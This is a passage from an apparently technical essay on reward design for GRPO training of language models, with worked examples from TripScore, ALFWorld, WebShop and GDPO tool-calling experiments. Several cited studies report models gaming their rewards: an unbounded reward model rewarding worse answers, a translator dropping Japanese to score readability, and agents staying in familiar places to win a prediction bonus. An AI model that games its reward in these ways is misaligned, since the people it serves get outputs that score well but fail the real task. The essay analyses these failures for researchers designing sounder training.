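The published pass rates make it possible to separate quality from failures. Let $F$ now be the share of plans that pass the format gate, $C$ the share of those that also pass the commonsense gate, and $Q$ the average reward of plans that pass both, including the 2 points for passing. A share $1-F$ earns −3, a share $F(1-C)$ earns 0, and a share $FC$ earns $Q$ on average, so

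$$\bar R = -3(1-F) + FCQ \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q = \frac{\bar R + 3(1-F)}{FC}$$

For GPT-5.4 on minimal requests, this gives (1.69 + 3 × 0.1782) / (0.8218 × 0.9202), or 2.94. The same calculation for other systems gives:

| System | $F$ | $C$ | Pass both | Average reward | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.18% | 92.02% | 75.6% | 1.69 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3-14B after GRPO | 84.91% | 94.56% | 80.3% | 1.87 | 2.89 |
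| Qwen3-32B without travel training | 42.32% | 95.13% | 40.3% | −0.53 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-8B without travel training | 27.14% | 94.98% | 25.8% | −1.31 | 3.40 |

Qwen3-32B scores 2.2 points lower than GPT-5.4, although its usable plans score slightly higher than GPT-5.4's. Format failures account for nearly all of the difference. Even if every usable plan from Qwen3-32B were perfect, its average reward would rise only to −0.48.

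The last row must contain an error, because usable plans for minimal requests can earn at most 3.1. Three other averages are also too high, at 3.39 for Qwen3-8B with a prompt to think step by step, and 3.60 and 3.25 for two methods that combine GPT-5.4 with a constraint solver. Rounding could shift these values by less than 0.03. The first version of the paper printed the average reward of passing plans in its own column, and those figures match the recovered ones, including the four impossible values, so the problem is in the published scores or weights. The current version omits the column.

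Some rows may also contain results from older models than the ones named. The current results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two solver methods on minimal requests are the same, including the running times, as those in the first version for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The results for GPT-5.4 without extra methods are new.

In the other 24 rows for minimal requests, $Q$ lies between 2.86 and 3.06. For a system like GPT-5.4, raising the format pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.057 to the average reward. To gain as much from quality, $Q$ would have to rise by 0.075, over a third of the range across those 24 rows. The average reward on minimal requests therefore mostly measures how often a planner avoids mistakes.

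Comparing $Q$ between systems can also mislead, because each system's average covers only the requests it passed. Qwen3-14B without travel training has a $Q$ of 3.06, above GPT-5.4's 2.94. But when Qu and colleagues compared the two on requests both had passed, GPT-5.4's plan had the higher TripScore in 72.6% of pairs. A likely reason is that the weaker model passes mainly on easy requests, since pass rates fall as trips get longer.

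For free-form requests, where the quality band is wider, the choice of penalty can determine which system scores higher. GPT-5.4 passes the format gate on 89.35% of these requests and has an average reward of 1.81. Claude Opus 4.6 passes on only 72.20% and averages 1.49, but its $Q$ is 3.75, compared with 3.03 for GPT-5.4. If a format failure earned 0, Claude would lead 2.32 to 2.13. The two systems tie when a format failure earns about −1.1, and the experts' judgments provide no basis for choosing a value above or below that.

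### What training improved

Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach it to imitate 2,094 plans by a stronger model, all of which had passed both gates. They then ran GRPO on minimal requests, with eight rollouts per request and only the scores that fixed rules can compute. As an alternative to GRPO, they tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which they sampled five plans per request from the SFT model and trained it to imitate the best one.

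The last two columns of this table show how often experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan in a separate comparison on requests where both models passed. These figures include only pairs on which all three experts agreed.

| Qwen3-14B | Pass both, minimal | Average reward, minimal | $Q$, minimal | Average reward, free-form | GPT-5.4 preferred, minimal | GPT-5.4 preferred, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
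| No travel training | 35.4% | −0.72 | 3.06 | −0.24 | 70.1% | 78.5% |
| SFT | 77.3% | 1.70 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 54.9% | 61.4% |
| RFT | 79.2% | 1.83 | 2.89 | 1.83 | 50.4% | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 80.3% | 1.87 | 2.89 | 2.20 | 47.7% | 51.3% |

SFT brought most of the improvement. GRPO then added 0.17 on minimal requests, about 0.15 of it because more plans passed and 0.02 because the usable plans were better. On free-form requests it added 0.31, although $Q$ fell from 3.57 to 3.52. GRPO beat RFT by only 0.04 on minimal requests, and for the smaller Qwen3-8B it finished 0.01 behind. Qu and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so differences this small could be chance.

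The expert comparison is more favourable to GRPO. The share of pairs in which experts preferred GPT-5.4 was 7 percentage points lower for the GRPO model than for the SFT model on minimal requests, and 10 points lower on free-form ones, which suggests that the usable plans got better. However, Qu and colleagues compared the two models only with GPT-5.4, not with each other.

They explain the gains by saying that GRPO mainly taught the model to follow rules. As evidence, they report that the trained model's usable free-form plans score 1.91 on the rule-based parts, compared with 1.88 for GPT-5.4's, but score slightly lower than GPT-5.4's on the parts that a language model rates. However, the rule-based figures cannot be on the published scale, where every usable plan earns at least 2.

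Training without a language model's ratings worked on minimal requests, which is less surprising given that the two missing soft criteria carry only 11% of the soft score. Ranking systems by the rule-based parts alone also closely matches the full ranking, with a correlation of 0.85. For free-form requests the rank correlation is −0.07, because fit with the request is worth up to 1.4 points and no fixed rule measures it. The training reward therefore included almost nothing about what free-form users ask for.

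Trip.com also ran a live A/B test of the trained model against its previous planner, a closed model from another provider. Users accepted 16.1% of 113,783 plans from the new model and 7.35% of 425,784 from the old one. Among plans that met the user's stated constraints, users accepted 32.6% from the new model and 18.9% from the old one. The company then replaced the old model completely.

These large differences in real behaviour are good evidence that the new planner suits Trip.com's users better, but weak evidence about the reward formula. The test compared two different models, one of which had learned from thousands of travel plans, and any sensible reward might have produced a similar gain. Qu and colleagues do not report a run with a different penalty.

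### What one failure does to a group

The effect of the penalty on training can be calculated from GRPO's formula. Suppose a share $p$ of the rollouts in a group fail and all earn the same reward. Let $v$ be the variance of the rewards among passing plans and $g$ the reward gap. The group's average then lies $pg$ below the average of the passing plans and $(1-p)g$ above the failing ones. The variance of the whole group is the average squared distance from its mean:

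$$(1-p)(v + p^2g^2) + p(1-p)^2g^2 = (1-p)v + p(1-p)g^2$$

GRPO divides by the square root of this. The gap enters as a square, so it quickly outweighs the differences among passing plans.

Seven passing plans with rewards of 2.6, 2.7, 2.8, 2.9, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 have an average of 2.86 and a variance of 0.025. If an eighth plan fails the format gate, $p$ is 1/8 and $g$ is 5.86. The quality term is then 0.022 and the failure term is 3.75, so the failure accounts for 99.4% of the variance. The standard deviation is 1.94, compared with 0.16 for the passing plans alone.

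| Eighth plan | Advantage of best plan | Advantage of weakest passing plan | Distance between them | Advantage of failing plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.53 | −1.62 | 3.14 | |
| Fails and earns 1.6 | +0.91 | −0.23 | 1.13 | −2.49 |
| Fails commonsense and earns 0 | +0.63 | +0.10 | 0.52 | −2.61 |
| Fails format and earns −3 | +0.50 | +0.24 | 0.26 | −2.64 |

One format failure reduces the distance between the best and weakest usable plans to about a twelfth of what it would otherwise be. The model still learns to prefer the better plan, but only slightly. If the failing plan earned 1.6 instead, it would still rank below every usable plan, and the distance would be more than four times as large.

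The larger penalty discourages failure only slightly more. The failing plan's advantage is −2.49 when it earns 1.6 and −2.64 when it earns −3. With one failure among eight rollouts, the advantage cannot fall below −2.65, however large the penalty. The larger penalty therefore mainly weakens the quality signal.

Groups with a format failure are probably common. After SFT, Qwen3-14B fails the format gate on 17.2% of minimal requests. If failures were independent, 78% of groups of eight would contain at least one failure. Failures cluster on difficult requests, which lowers this share. But training rollouts use a high sampling temperature, which makes the output more random and probably raises it.

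Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect for rewards in general in *MO-GRPO*. They prove that when uncorrelated rewards are added, the advantage's correlation with each reward is proportional to that reward's standard deviation. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, for example, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. They also trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model returned simple English with no Japanese characters and scored 0.99 for readability. They propose normalising each reward separately before adding them.

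In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward with a large scale supplies 91% of the variance that GRPO uses to normalise. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when a designer adds penalties to the reward before normalisation, changing the weight of one constraint also changes the influence of every other constraint.

TripScore's format penalty therefore weakens the commonsense gate as well as the quality scores. Suppose six plans earn 2.86 each, one visits a closed museum and one has a format error. TripScore gives the two failures rewards of 0 and −3, so the museum plan gets an advantage of −0.87. With rewards of 1.8 and 1.6, it would get −1.53. If about half the plans in a group have format errors, the group's average reward drops below 0, and training encourages the plan with the closed museum. This can help a model that still struggles to write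 readable files, but such a model would learn the same from a smaller penalty. In a group where every plan fails, rewards of 0 and −3 produce the same advantages as 1.8 and 1.6, because advantages depend only on the relative distances between rewards.

### What a large gap buys

With a large penalty, a given gain in quality makes up for fewer additional failures. Starting from one format failure in eight, a gain of 0.1 in average quality can offset about 1.5 extra percentage points of failures when a failure earns −3, and about 6.4 when it earns 1.6.

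GRPO provides only part of this protection. The exchange rate is based on the assumption that training raises the average reward, but GRPO rescales the rewards in each group separately. In the group of seven passing plans, the best and weakest differ by 0.5 in quality, which becomes 3.14 after rescaling. In the group with a format failure, the best plan and the failing one differ by 6.1, which also becomes 3.14. On easy requests, where every plan passes, the model therefore gets a strong push towards higher quality whatever the penalty is, and this can increase failures on harder requests.

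In groups that contain failures, the penalty reduces the reward for ambitious plans. These are the requests where the model still makes mistakes. A designer may want this early in training, when a working plan matters more than a slightly better one. But the model then learns little about quality on difficult requests until it has almost stopped failing them.

The closest experiment comes from another field. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to turn descriptions of business procedures into flow charts. A valid chart earned the average of three quality scores, each from 0 to 1, and an invalid one earned either −1 or 0. The training method normalised rewards within groups of four, as GRPO does. They trained two models under both penalties, each with and without SFT beforehand, and tested them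 on 105 descriptions. Averaging their three quality scores gives this comparison:

| Model | Valid charts, failure earns −1 | Valid charts, failure earns 0 | Quality, failure earns −1 | Quality, failure earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 102 | 99 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B after SFT | 101 | 104 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without SFT | 88 | 76 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B without SFT | 94 | 97 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

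Llama without SFT is the only row with more valid charts and lower quality under the larger penalty of −1. With that penalty, both Qwen models produced slightly fewer valid charts, but the charts were better. The larger penalty therefore did not consistently increase validity at the expense of quality.

After SFT, Qwen trained without the negative penalty drew almost the same simple chart for every description. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents this because different procedures need different valid structures. But the repeated chart was valid for 104 of the 105 descriptions, so a penalty for invalid charts would hardly have discouraged it once the model had found it. It also scored lower on average than the more varied charts from the model trained with the −1 penalty. The model trained without the penalty seems to have got stuck on a mediocre solution, which the penalty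 may have helped the other model avoid earlier in training.

The penalty made little difference for Llama after SFT, which they argue is because the model already produced valid charts reliably. But in their results, only 36 of its 105 charts were valid before reinforcement learning. Chance is also hard to rule out because each setting was run only once. Two mathematically identical versions of the reward led to Llama models whose scores for following the notation's rules differed by 0.059.

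The experiment also changes the gap much less than a change to TripScore would. Lowering the reward for failure from 0 to −1 roughly doubles the gap, from about 0.8 to 1.8. Lowering it from 1.6 to −3 in the travel example makes the gap almost five times as large. A direct test would train the same travel planner under both rewards with several random seeds, then compare failure rates on all requests and quality on the requests where both versions pass.

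## The ALFWorld prediction bonus: a small bounded reward that took over training

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives as its first design principle that the reward used in training should be bounded. The reason comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training method older than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, and uses those predictions to compute advantages. Very large rewards make the critic's task harder, and its errors then distort the training updates.

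Their experiments used rewards from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Without a bound, the scores kept rising while the answers got worse. One model, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, wrote at length about beaches and snorkelling but gave no prices. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained on the unbounded reward won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with its own starting version. When Fu and colleagues passed the reward through an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, the model won 70.8%. A simple ceiling on the reward also improved the answers.

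The type of bound matters. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average left the model with a win rate of 0%, perhaps because the limits could rise along with the scores. Fu and colleagues also prove that a bounded reward limits the variance the critic has to handle, but at their discount factor of 0.999 the proven limit is a million, which is too high to be useful, so the support for bounding rewards comes from the experiments.

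The S-shaped reward had a smaller and mixed benefit with GRPO, which has no critic to protect. A Llama model's win rate was about 62% with it and 52% without it, but a Qwen model did slightly better without it, at 84% compared with 81%. GRPO also rescales the rewards in every group, so limiting a reward term does not limit its influence on the update.

### A bonus for predicting the next observation

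*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how large that influence can become. Wang trained Qwen3 models as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In ALFWorld, the agent receives a reward of 10 if it completes its task within 50 steps and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that rarely succeeds gets little feedback, so Wang added a bonus for predicting what would happen next. At each step the agent predicted its location, whether it would see any objects, and the state of containers. A fixed rule scored the prediction's accuracy against the next observation, giving a value $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1.

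The bonus at each step was the change in accuracy since the previous step, times a coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_t \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = \lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$$

Accuracy can change by at most 1, so the bonus can change the episode's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. This satisfies the weight condition for ranked rules by a wide margin, because no failing episode can score close to a successful one.

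Success nevertheless fell almost to zero at every model size:

| Task and model | Success without the bonus | Success with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-1.7B | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| WebShop with 1,000 products, Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| WebShop with 1.18 million products, Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 0.5% |

The study lists 74 runs, three of them unfinished, and many test other ways of using the predictions. Eleven runs on these two tasks kept the bonus in place and divided by the group's standard deviation as usual, and all eleven collapsed.

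The collapsed agents had become very good at predicting. In a replay of 12 episodes, the collapsed version of the smallest model repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode, while a healthy model of the same size repeated itself 21% of the time and visited 4.6. The collapsed model also made fewer invalid moves. The study takes its name from an old puzzle about theories that minds try to minimise surprise: why doesn't such a mind stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

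### How the coefficient cancels

When every rollout in a group fails, they all get the same task reward, $C$. Let $s_i$ be the total change in prediction accuracy in rollout $i$, and $p_i$ its penalties for invalid actions, at 0.1 each. The rollout's reward is then $C + \lambda s_i - p_i$. Subtracting the group mean removes $C$, which leaves

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s) - (p_i - \bar p)}{\text{std}(\lambda s - p) + \epsilon}$$

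where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, here 0.000001, that prevents division by zero. If the bonus varies much more within the group than the penalties do, and by much more than $\epsilon$, the other terms hardly matter:

$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\text{std}(s)}$$

The coefficient has disappeared. Take four rollouts with no invalid actions, whose accuracy rises by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

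| Rise in accuracy | Advantage if all fail, λ = 0.1 | Advantage if all fail, λ = 0.01 | Advantage if only the top one succeeds, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1.732 |
| 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.573 |
| 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.577 |
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.582 |

When one of the four rollouts succeeds, the bonus separates the second rollout from the last by less than 0.01. When all four fail, it separates the same two by 1.79, almost 200 times as much.

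In principle, a small enough coefficient would stop this. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) keeps $\epsilon$ in the calculation for a similar bonus and shows that the denominator becomes $\text{std}(s) + \epsilon/\lambda$. In the example above, the advantages would halve only when $\lambda$ fell to about 0.0000045.

The advantages can't grow without limit, however. Among $n$ normalised scores, none can exceed

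$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A score reaches this limit when all the other scores are equal and it differs from them. The formula assumes a standard deviation that divides by $n-1$. The worked examples here divide by $n$ instead, which makes the limit $\sqrt{n-1}$, or 1.73 rather than 1.5 for four rollouts.

Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in all-fail groups, which is impossible with only four scores. The training software treated each step as a separate sample and pooled the steps of all four rollouts, up to 200 of them, which raises the limit to about 14. This is also why the cap on the episode's total gave no protection. If accuracy rises by 0.5 and then falls by 0.5, the two steps add nothing to the total, but training still encourages the first step and discourages the second.

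The agent's prediction accuracy usually falls when it goes somewhere unfamiliar and rises when it returns to a familiar place, so training favours staying in familiar places. The agent then completes fewer tasks, more groups contain only failures, and the bonus determines more of the updates. In two runs where the share of all-fail groups was tracked, that share reached 100% as the success rate reached zero.

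### Testing the explanation

If the explanation is right, a smaller coefficient should not help, but removing the division by the standard deviation should, and so should skipping the all-fail groups. Wang tested all three changes on Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld. The middle column shows the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games. The last column shows results from a separate test on 140 games, which covered only some of the runs.

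| Training set-up | Success late in training | Success in the 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Bonus, λ = 0.1 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Bonus, λ = 0.03 | 0.0% | |
| Bonus, λ = 0.01 | 1.0% | |
| Bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Bonus, all-fail groups skipped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Bonus normalised separately and capped at 0.1 | 31.2% | 27.9% |

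Cutting the coefficient to a tenth changed neither the outcome nor the size of the advantages, which reached about 7 at both ends of the coefficient range. The invalid-action penalties also vary within all-fail groups, and Wang did not record how much of the variation came from the bonus or the penalties, so this result alone doesn't prove that the bonus was responsible. But the runs without a bonus had the same penalties and did not collapse.

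Removing only the division brought success back to the level reached without the bonus, but no higher, so the bonus still didn't help. Skipping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse. Wang calls this a partial rescue because success late in training was ten points below the ordinary run, but in the larger test the gap was two points, well within the uncertainty.

Both remedies have to come early. Wang continued training a collapsed model without the standard deviation, and success stayed at zero for all 50 additional steps. By then every rollout failed and every prediction was right, so the rewards barely differed and the model had almost nothing to learn from.

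The WebShop results show that all-fail groups are only the extreme case. WebShop grades each purchase by how well it matches the request, so the task rewards in a group are rarely identical, but the bonus can still dominate when they are close together. In the smaller shop, where tasks are easier, the bonus held the success rate down from the start, and removing the standard deviation brought the rate back to 57.5%.

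These results come from one author, who used one family of small models and mostly one run per setting. The bonus is also unusual because it scores the model's own predictions, which an agent can make come true by going somewhere predictable. To test how much this matters, Wang replaced the bonus with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23.4% rather than zero. Amplified noise can therefore do serious damage by itself, but the complete collapse seems to need a bonus that the model can control.

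### The same effect in mathematics

Magnified score differences were known before this study. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the problem "illusory advantage" and proposes a method for training image generators that is meant to address it. The closest independent test of the case where every attempt fails is in Yu's *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026). Yu trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. A correct answer earned 1, and every answer lost up to 0.3 for length, so when all five attempts at a problem were wrong, the shortest got the highest advantage. Accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs, and answers shrank to a few tokens. Training also collapsed with maximum deductions of 0.1 and 0.5. In a single run without division by the standard deviation, accuracy stayed at 72%.

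Yu also found that the other remedy can fail when the reward includes length. As Bay and Yearick explain, the DAPO method discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. With length in the reward, five wrong answers of different lengths get different rewards, so the filter keeps them. Filtering on the full reward ended at 4% accuracy, and filtering on correctness alone ended at 75%. A designer who wants to skip groups in which every answer fails should therefore filter on the gate alone.

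*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the prompts whose rewards vary most in absolute terms. In the four-rollout example, the reward variance is 0.0005 when all fail and 18.9 when one succeeds, so this filter would probably discard the all-fail group. It gives no such protection if every rollout in the batch fails, because it can then rank prompts only by differences in the bonus.

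Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* even when the length term for wrong answers has a weight of only 0.01. Their evidence is weaker because one of their two runs without that term also collapsed. Their printed formula also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, which contradicts their explanation that it pushes answers to be shorter. They argue that advantages can grow towards infinity when rewards are nearly equal, but the limit on normalised scores rules this out.

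### Soft credit for outputs that fail

A penalty large enough to rank every valid travel plan above every invalid one has no effect in a group that contains no valid plan. In the Lisbon example, the reward was the quality score minus 1.1 for each failed gate. Suppose all four plans in a group are broken files, with quality scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Each loses 1.1, the deductions cancel, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training still pushes the model at full strength towards better writing in files that nobody can open. Raising the penalty to 100 would give the same advantages.

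Such groups are common early in training, when most outputs fail. In groups with both valid and invalid outputs, the reward gap keeps the influence of soft credit small, as the variance formula from the TripScore case shows.

The product $F \times C \times Q$ avoids the problem because all four broken files earn zero. TripScore's flat −3 for format failures has the same effect. When every reward in a group is identical, the model learns nothing from that group. This is better than learning the wrong thing, but it means the model gets no training signal from requests it always fails.

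Cancellation is useful when every output passes the gate. Gwak and Ritter gave a bonus of at most 0.05, and only to answers that agreed with the majority. When all the answers agreed, the small bonus became a full-strength signal about which reasoning to prefer, so the model could learn from groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by about two percentage points. The majority can be wrong, though, and the bonus then rewards reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

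Credit for failing outputs doesn't always do harm either. Yu tried a reward that scored wrong answers higher if they were in the expected format, and accuracy held at about 75%, again in a single run. The higher-scoring failures were still complete attempts at the problem, whereas the length penalty gave higher scores to answers too short to contain any working. Before giving soft credit to failures, a designer can check which failing output would score highest and whether a model that produced more like it would be closer to passing.

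## Tool calls and length limits: normalising each reward separately

TripScore's large penalty obscured differences in quality, and the prediction bonus in ALFWorld dominated the reward whenever every attempt failed. Both problems arise because GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. Its method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization from NVIDIA, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same change in 2025. Liu and colleagues added a final rescaling across the batch and tested the method on tool calls, mathematics and code.

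### What adding the rewards first loses

Suppose two rollouts answer the same question, and each can earn 1 point for format and 1 for correctness. Their totals are then 0, 1 or 2. These are the advantages under three methods, with a standard deviation that divides by $n-1$:

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
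| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. An answer that beats the other on both checks therefore gets the same advantage as one that beats it on a single check. Under GDPO, an answer gets 0.71 for each check it wins.

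Larger groups lose information in another way. Take four answers, of which one has a format error and two are wrong (from here on, the standard deviation divides by $n$):

| Answer | Format | Correctness | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed and correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| Well-formed but wrong (two answers) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Correct but malformed | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

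GRPO treats the wrong answers and the malformed one alike because their totals are equal. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an image-captioning study at Apple, proves the general version of this result for continuous scores. Once the rewards are added together, training can't distinguish between combinations with the same total.

It is debatable whether this is a flaw. A designer who gives format and correctness equal weight has chosen to treat a malformed correct answer and a well-formed wrong one as equally good, and GRPO scores them equally. GDPO separates them only because format errors happen to be rarer than wrong answers in this group. If there were two format errors and one wrong answer, GDPO would discourage the wrong answer more.

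Liu and colleagues also overstate the gain in one example, where three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another. Each rollout's total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give them nonzero advantages. But each rollout's second reward is 1 minus its first, so the two cancel exactly after normalisation unless the designer weights them differently.

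GDPO first computes a separate advantage for each reward $k$ and rollout $j$, and then takes a weighted sum:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)} \qquad\qquad A^{(j)} = w_1 A_1^{(j)} + \dots + w_n A_n^{(j)}$$

These means and standard deviations cover the rollouts for one question. The last step uses all the rollouts in the training batch, 2,048 of them in the tool-calling experiment:

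$$\hat A^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The advantages in each group already add up to zero, so the batch mean is also zero and the batch normalisation step only divides every advantage by the same number. This stops the advantages from growing as designers add rewards, and it preserves the difference between 0.71 and 1.41, which a second normalisation within each group would erase. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without the batch step.

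Separate normalisation also removes each reward's original scale. A format check that returns 0 or 1 has the same effect as one that returns 0 or 100. If the check is a separate reward, the size of its penalty, which mattered so much in TripScore, has no influence, and only the weights $w_k$ can prioritise one reward over another.

### The tool-calling experiment

A language model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and parameters in a form that software can read. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 tool-calling tasks for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and depended on how many tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the reference.

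For a single call with two parameters, the maximum match score is 4: one point for the tool, one for the parameter names and one for each value. A model that gets one value wrong scores 3, so its reward is 6 × 3/4 − 3, or 1.5. That mistake lowers the reward by 1.5 points, which is more than the format reward. A malformed output with a perfect call therefore gets a higher total (3) than a well-formed output with one wrong value (2.5). The format reward would have to be worth more than 6 to work as a gate in a plain sum.

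These are the averages over five training runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
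| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scored higher on both measures at both model sizes, though the difference in format was only 0.6 points for the larger model. Liu and colleagues don't report how much these benchmark scores varied between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

In *SAW*, a separate group, He, Bi and colleagues (2026), got mixed results on the same task, using a newer version of the benchmark. With the 1.5B model, GDPO scored 33.8% and GRPO 32.6%. With the 3B model, GDPO scored 35.6% and GRPO 36.3%. They averaged over four evaluations rather than several training runs, so random variation in training could explain either difference.

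### Why the format reward stayed at zero

Surprisingly, GRPO without the standard deviation learned correctness but not format. Its correctness reward during training rose about as high as GDPO's and higher than ordinary GRPO's, but its format reward never rose much. Its average format score of 0% means all five runs ended with practically no well-formed outputs, fewer than before training.

The sixfold difference in range is an obvious suspect, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO adds the same two rewards with the same ranges. Within one group, dividing the total by its standard deviation leaves the balance between format and correctness unchanged. What changes is the balance between groups:

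| Group of four | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness 3, 3, −3, −3 and equal format | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +3, +3, −3, −3 |
| Equal correctness and format 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

Division rescales each group's rewards, so a group that differs only in format influences the model as much as one that differs only in correctness. Without division, the format group has a sixth of the influence. On this interpretation, the difference in range held back the format reward, but only without division.

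The training curves from He and colleagues fit this. Under ordinary GRPO, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward stayed near zero until then. The model seems to learn format mainly from groups in which correctness no longer varies, and removing the division weakens learning from these groups the most. It is still unclear why format compliance ended at zero instead of rising slowly. Well-formed outputs may have been slightly less accurate early on. If so, the stronger correctness reward would have trained the model away from them. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. Repeating the run with both rewards scaled from 0 to 1 would test the range explanation directly, but they do not report doing this.

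Ichihara and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simpler setting, where an agent repeatedly chose among 50 options and received three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, with or without the division, while separate normalisation learned all three. In their translation experiments, a language model compared each trained model's output with the untrained model's. GRPO without the division had a higher win rate than ordinary GRPO in four of five cases, but separate normalisation had the highest in all five.

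In other experiments, leaving out the division by the standard deviation clearly helped. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on quality scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. When they multiplied quality by a score for how much an answer differed from the others in its group, removing the division raised the win rate from 51.6% to 55.2% and the number of distinct answers in a novelty test from 3.35 to 5.49. In mathematics, where the quality reward was either right or wrong, removing the division made little difference.

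They attribute the difference to noise in the quality scores, which the division magnifies when answers are about equally good. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

The two sets of results are compatible. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. This is useful for an exact format check with a small range, but harmful for a noisy quality score or a bonus like ALFWorld's. Wang made that bonus safe by removing the division. A designer who does the same should first put the rewards on comparable scales.

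### Limiting the length of mathematical answers

Liu and colleagues' other main experiment used two rewards that conflict. They trained models on 40,000 competition problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped at first. Correctness then recovered better with GDPO, and with GRPO it started to fall again after about 400 steps.

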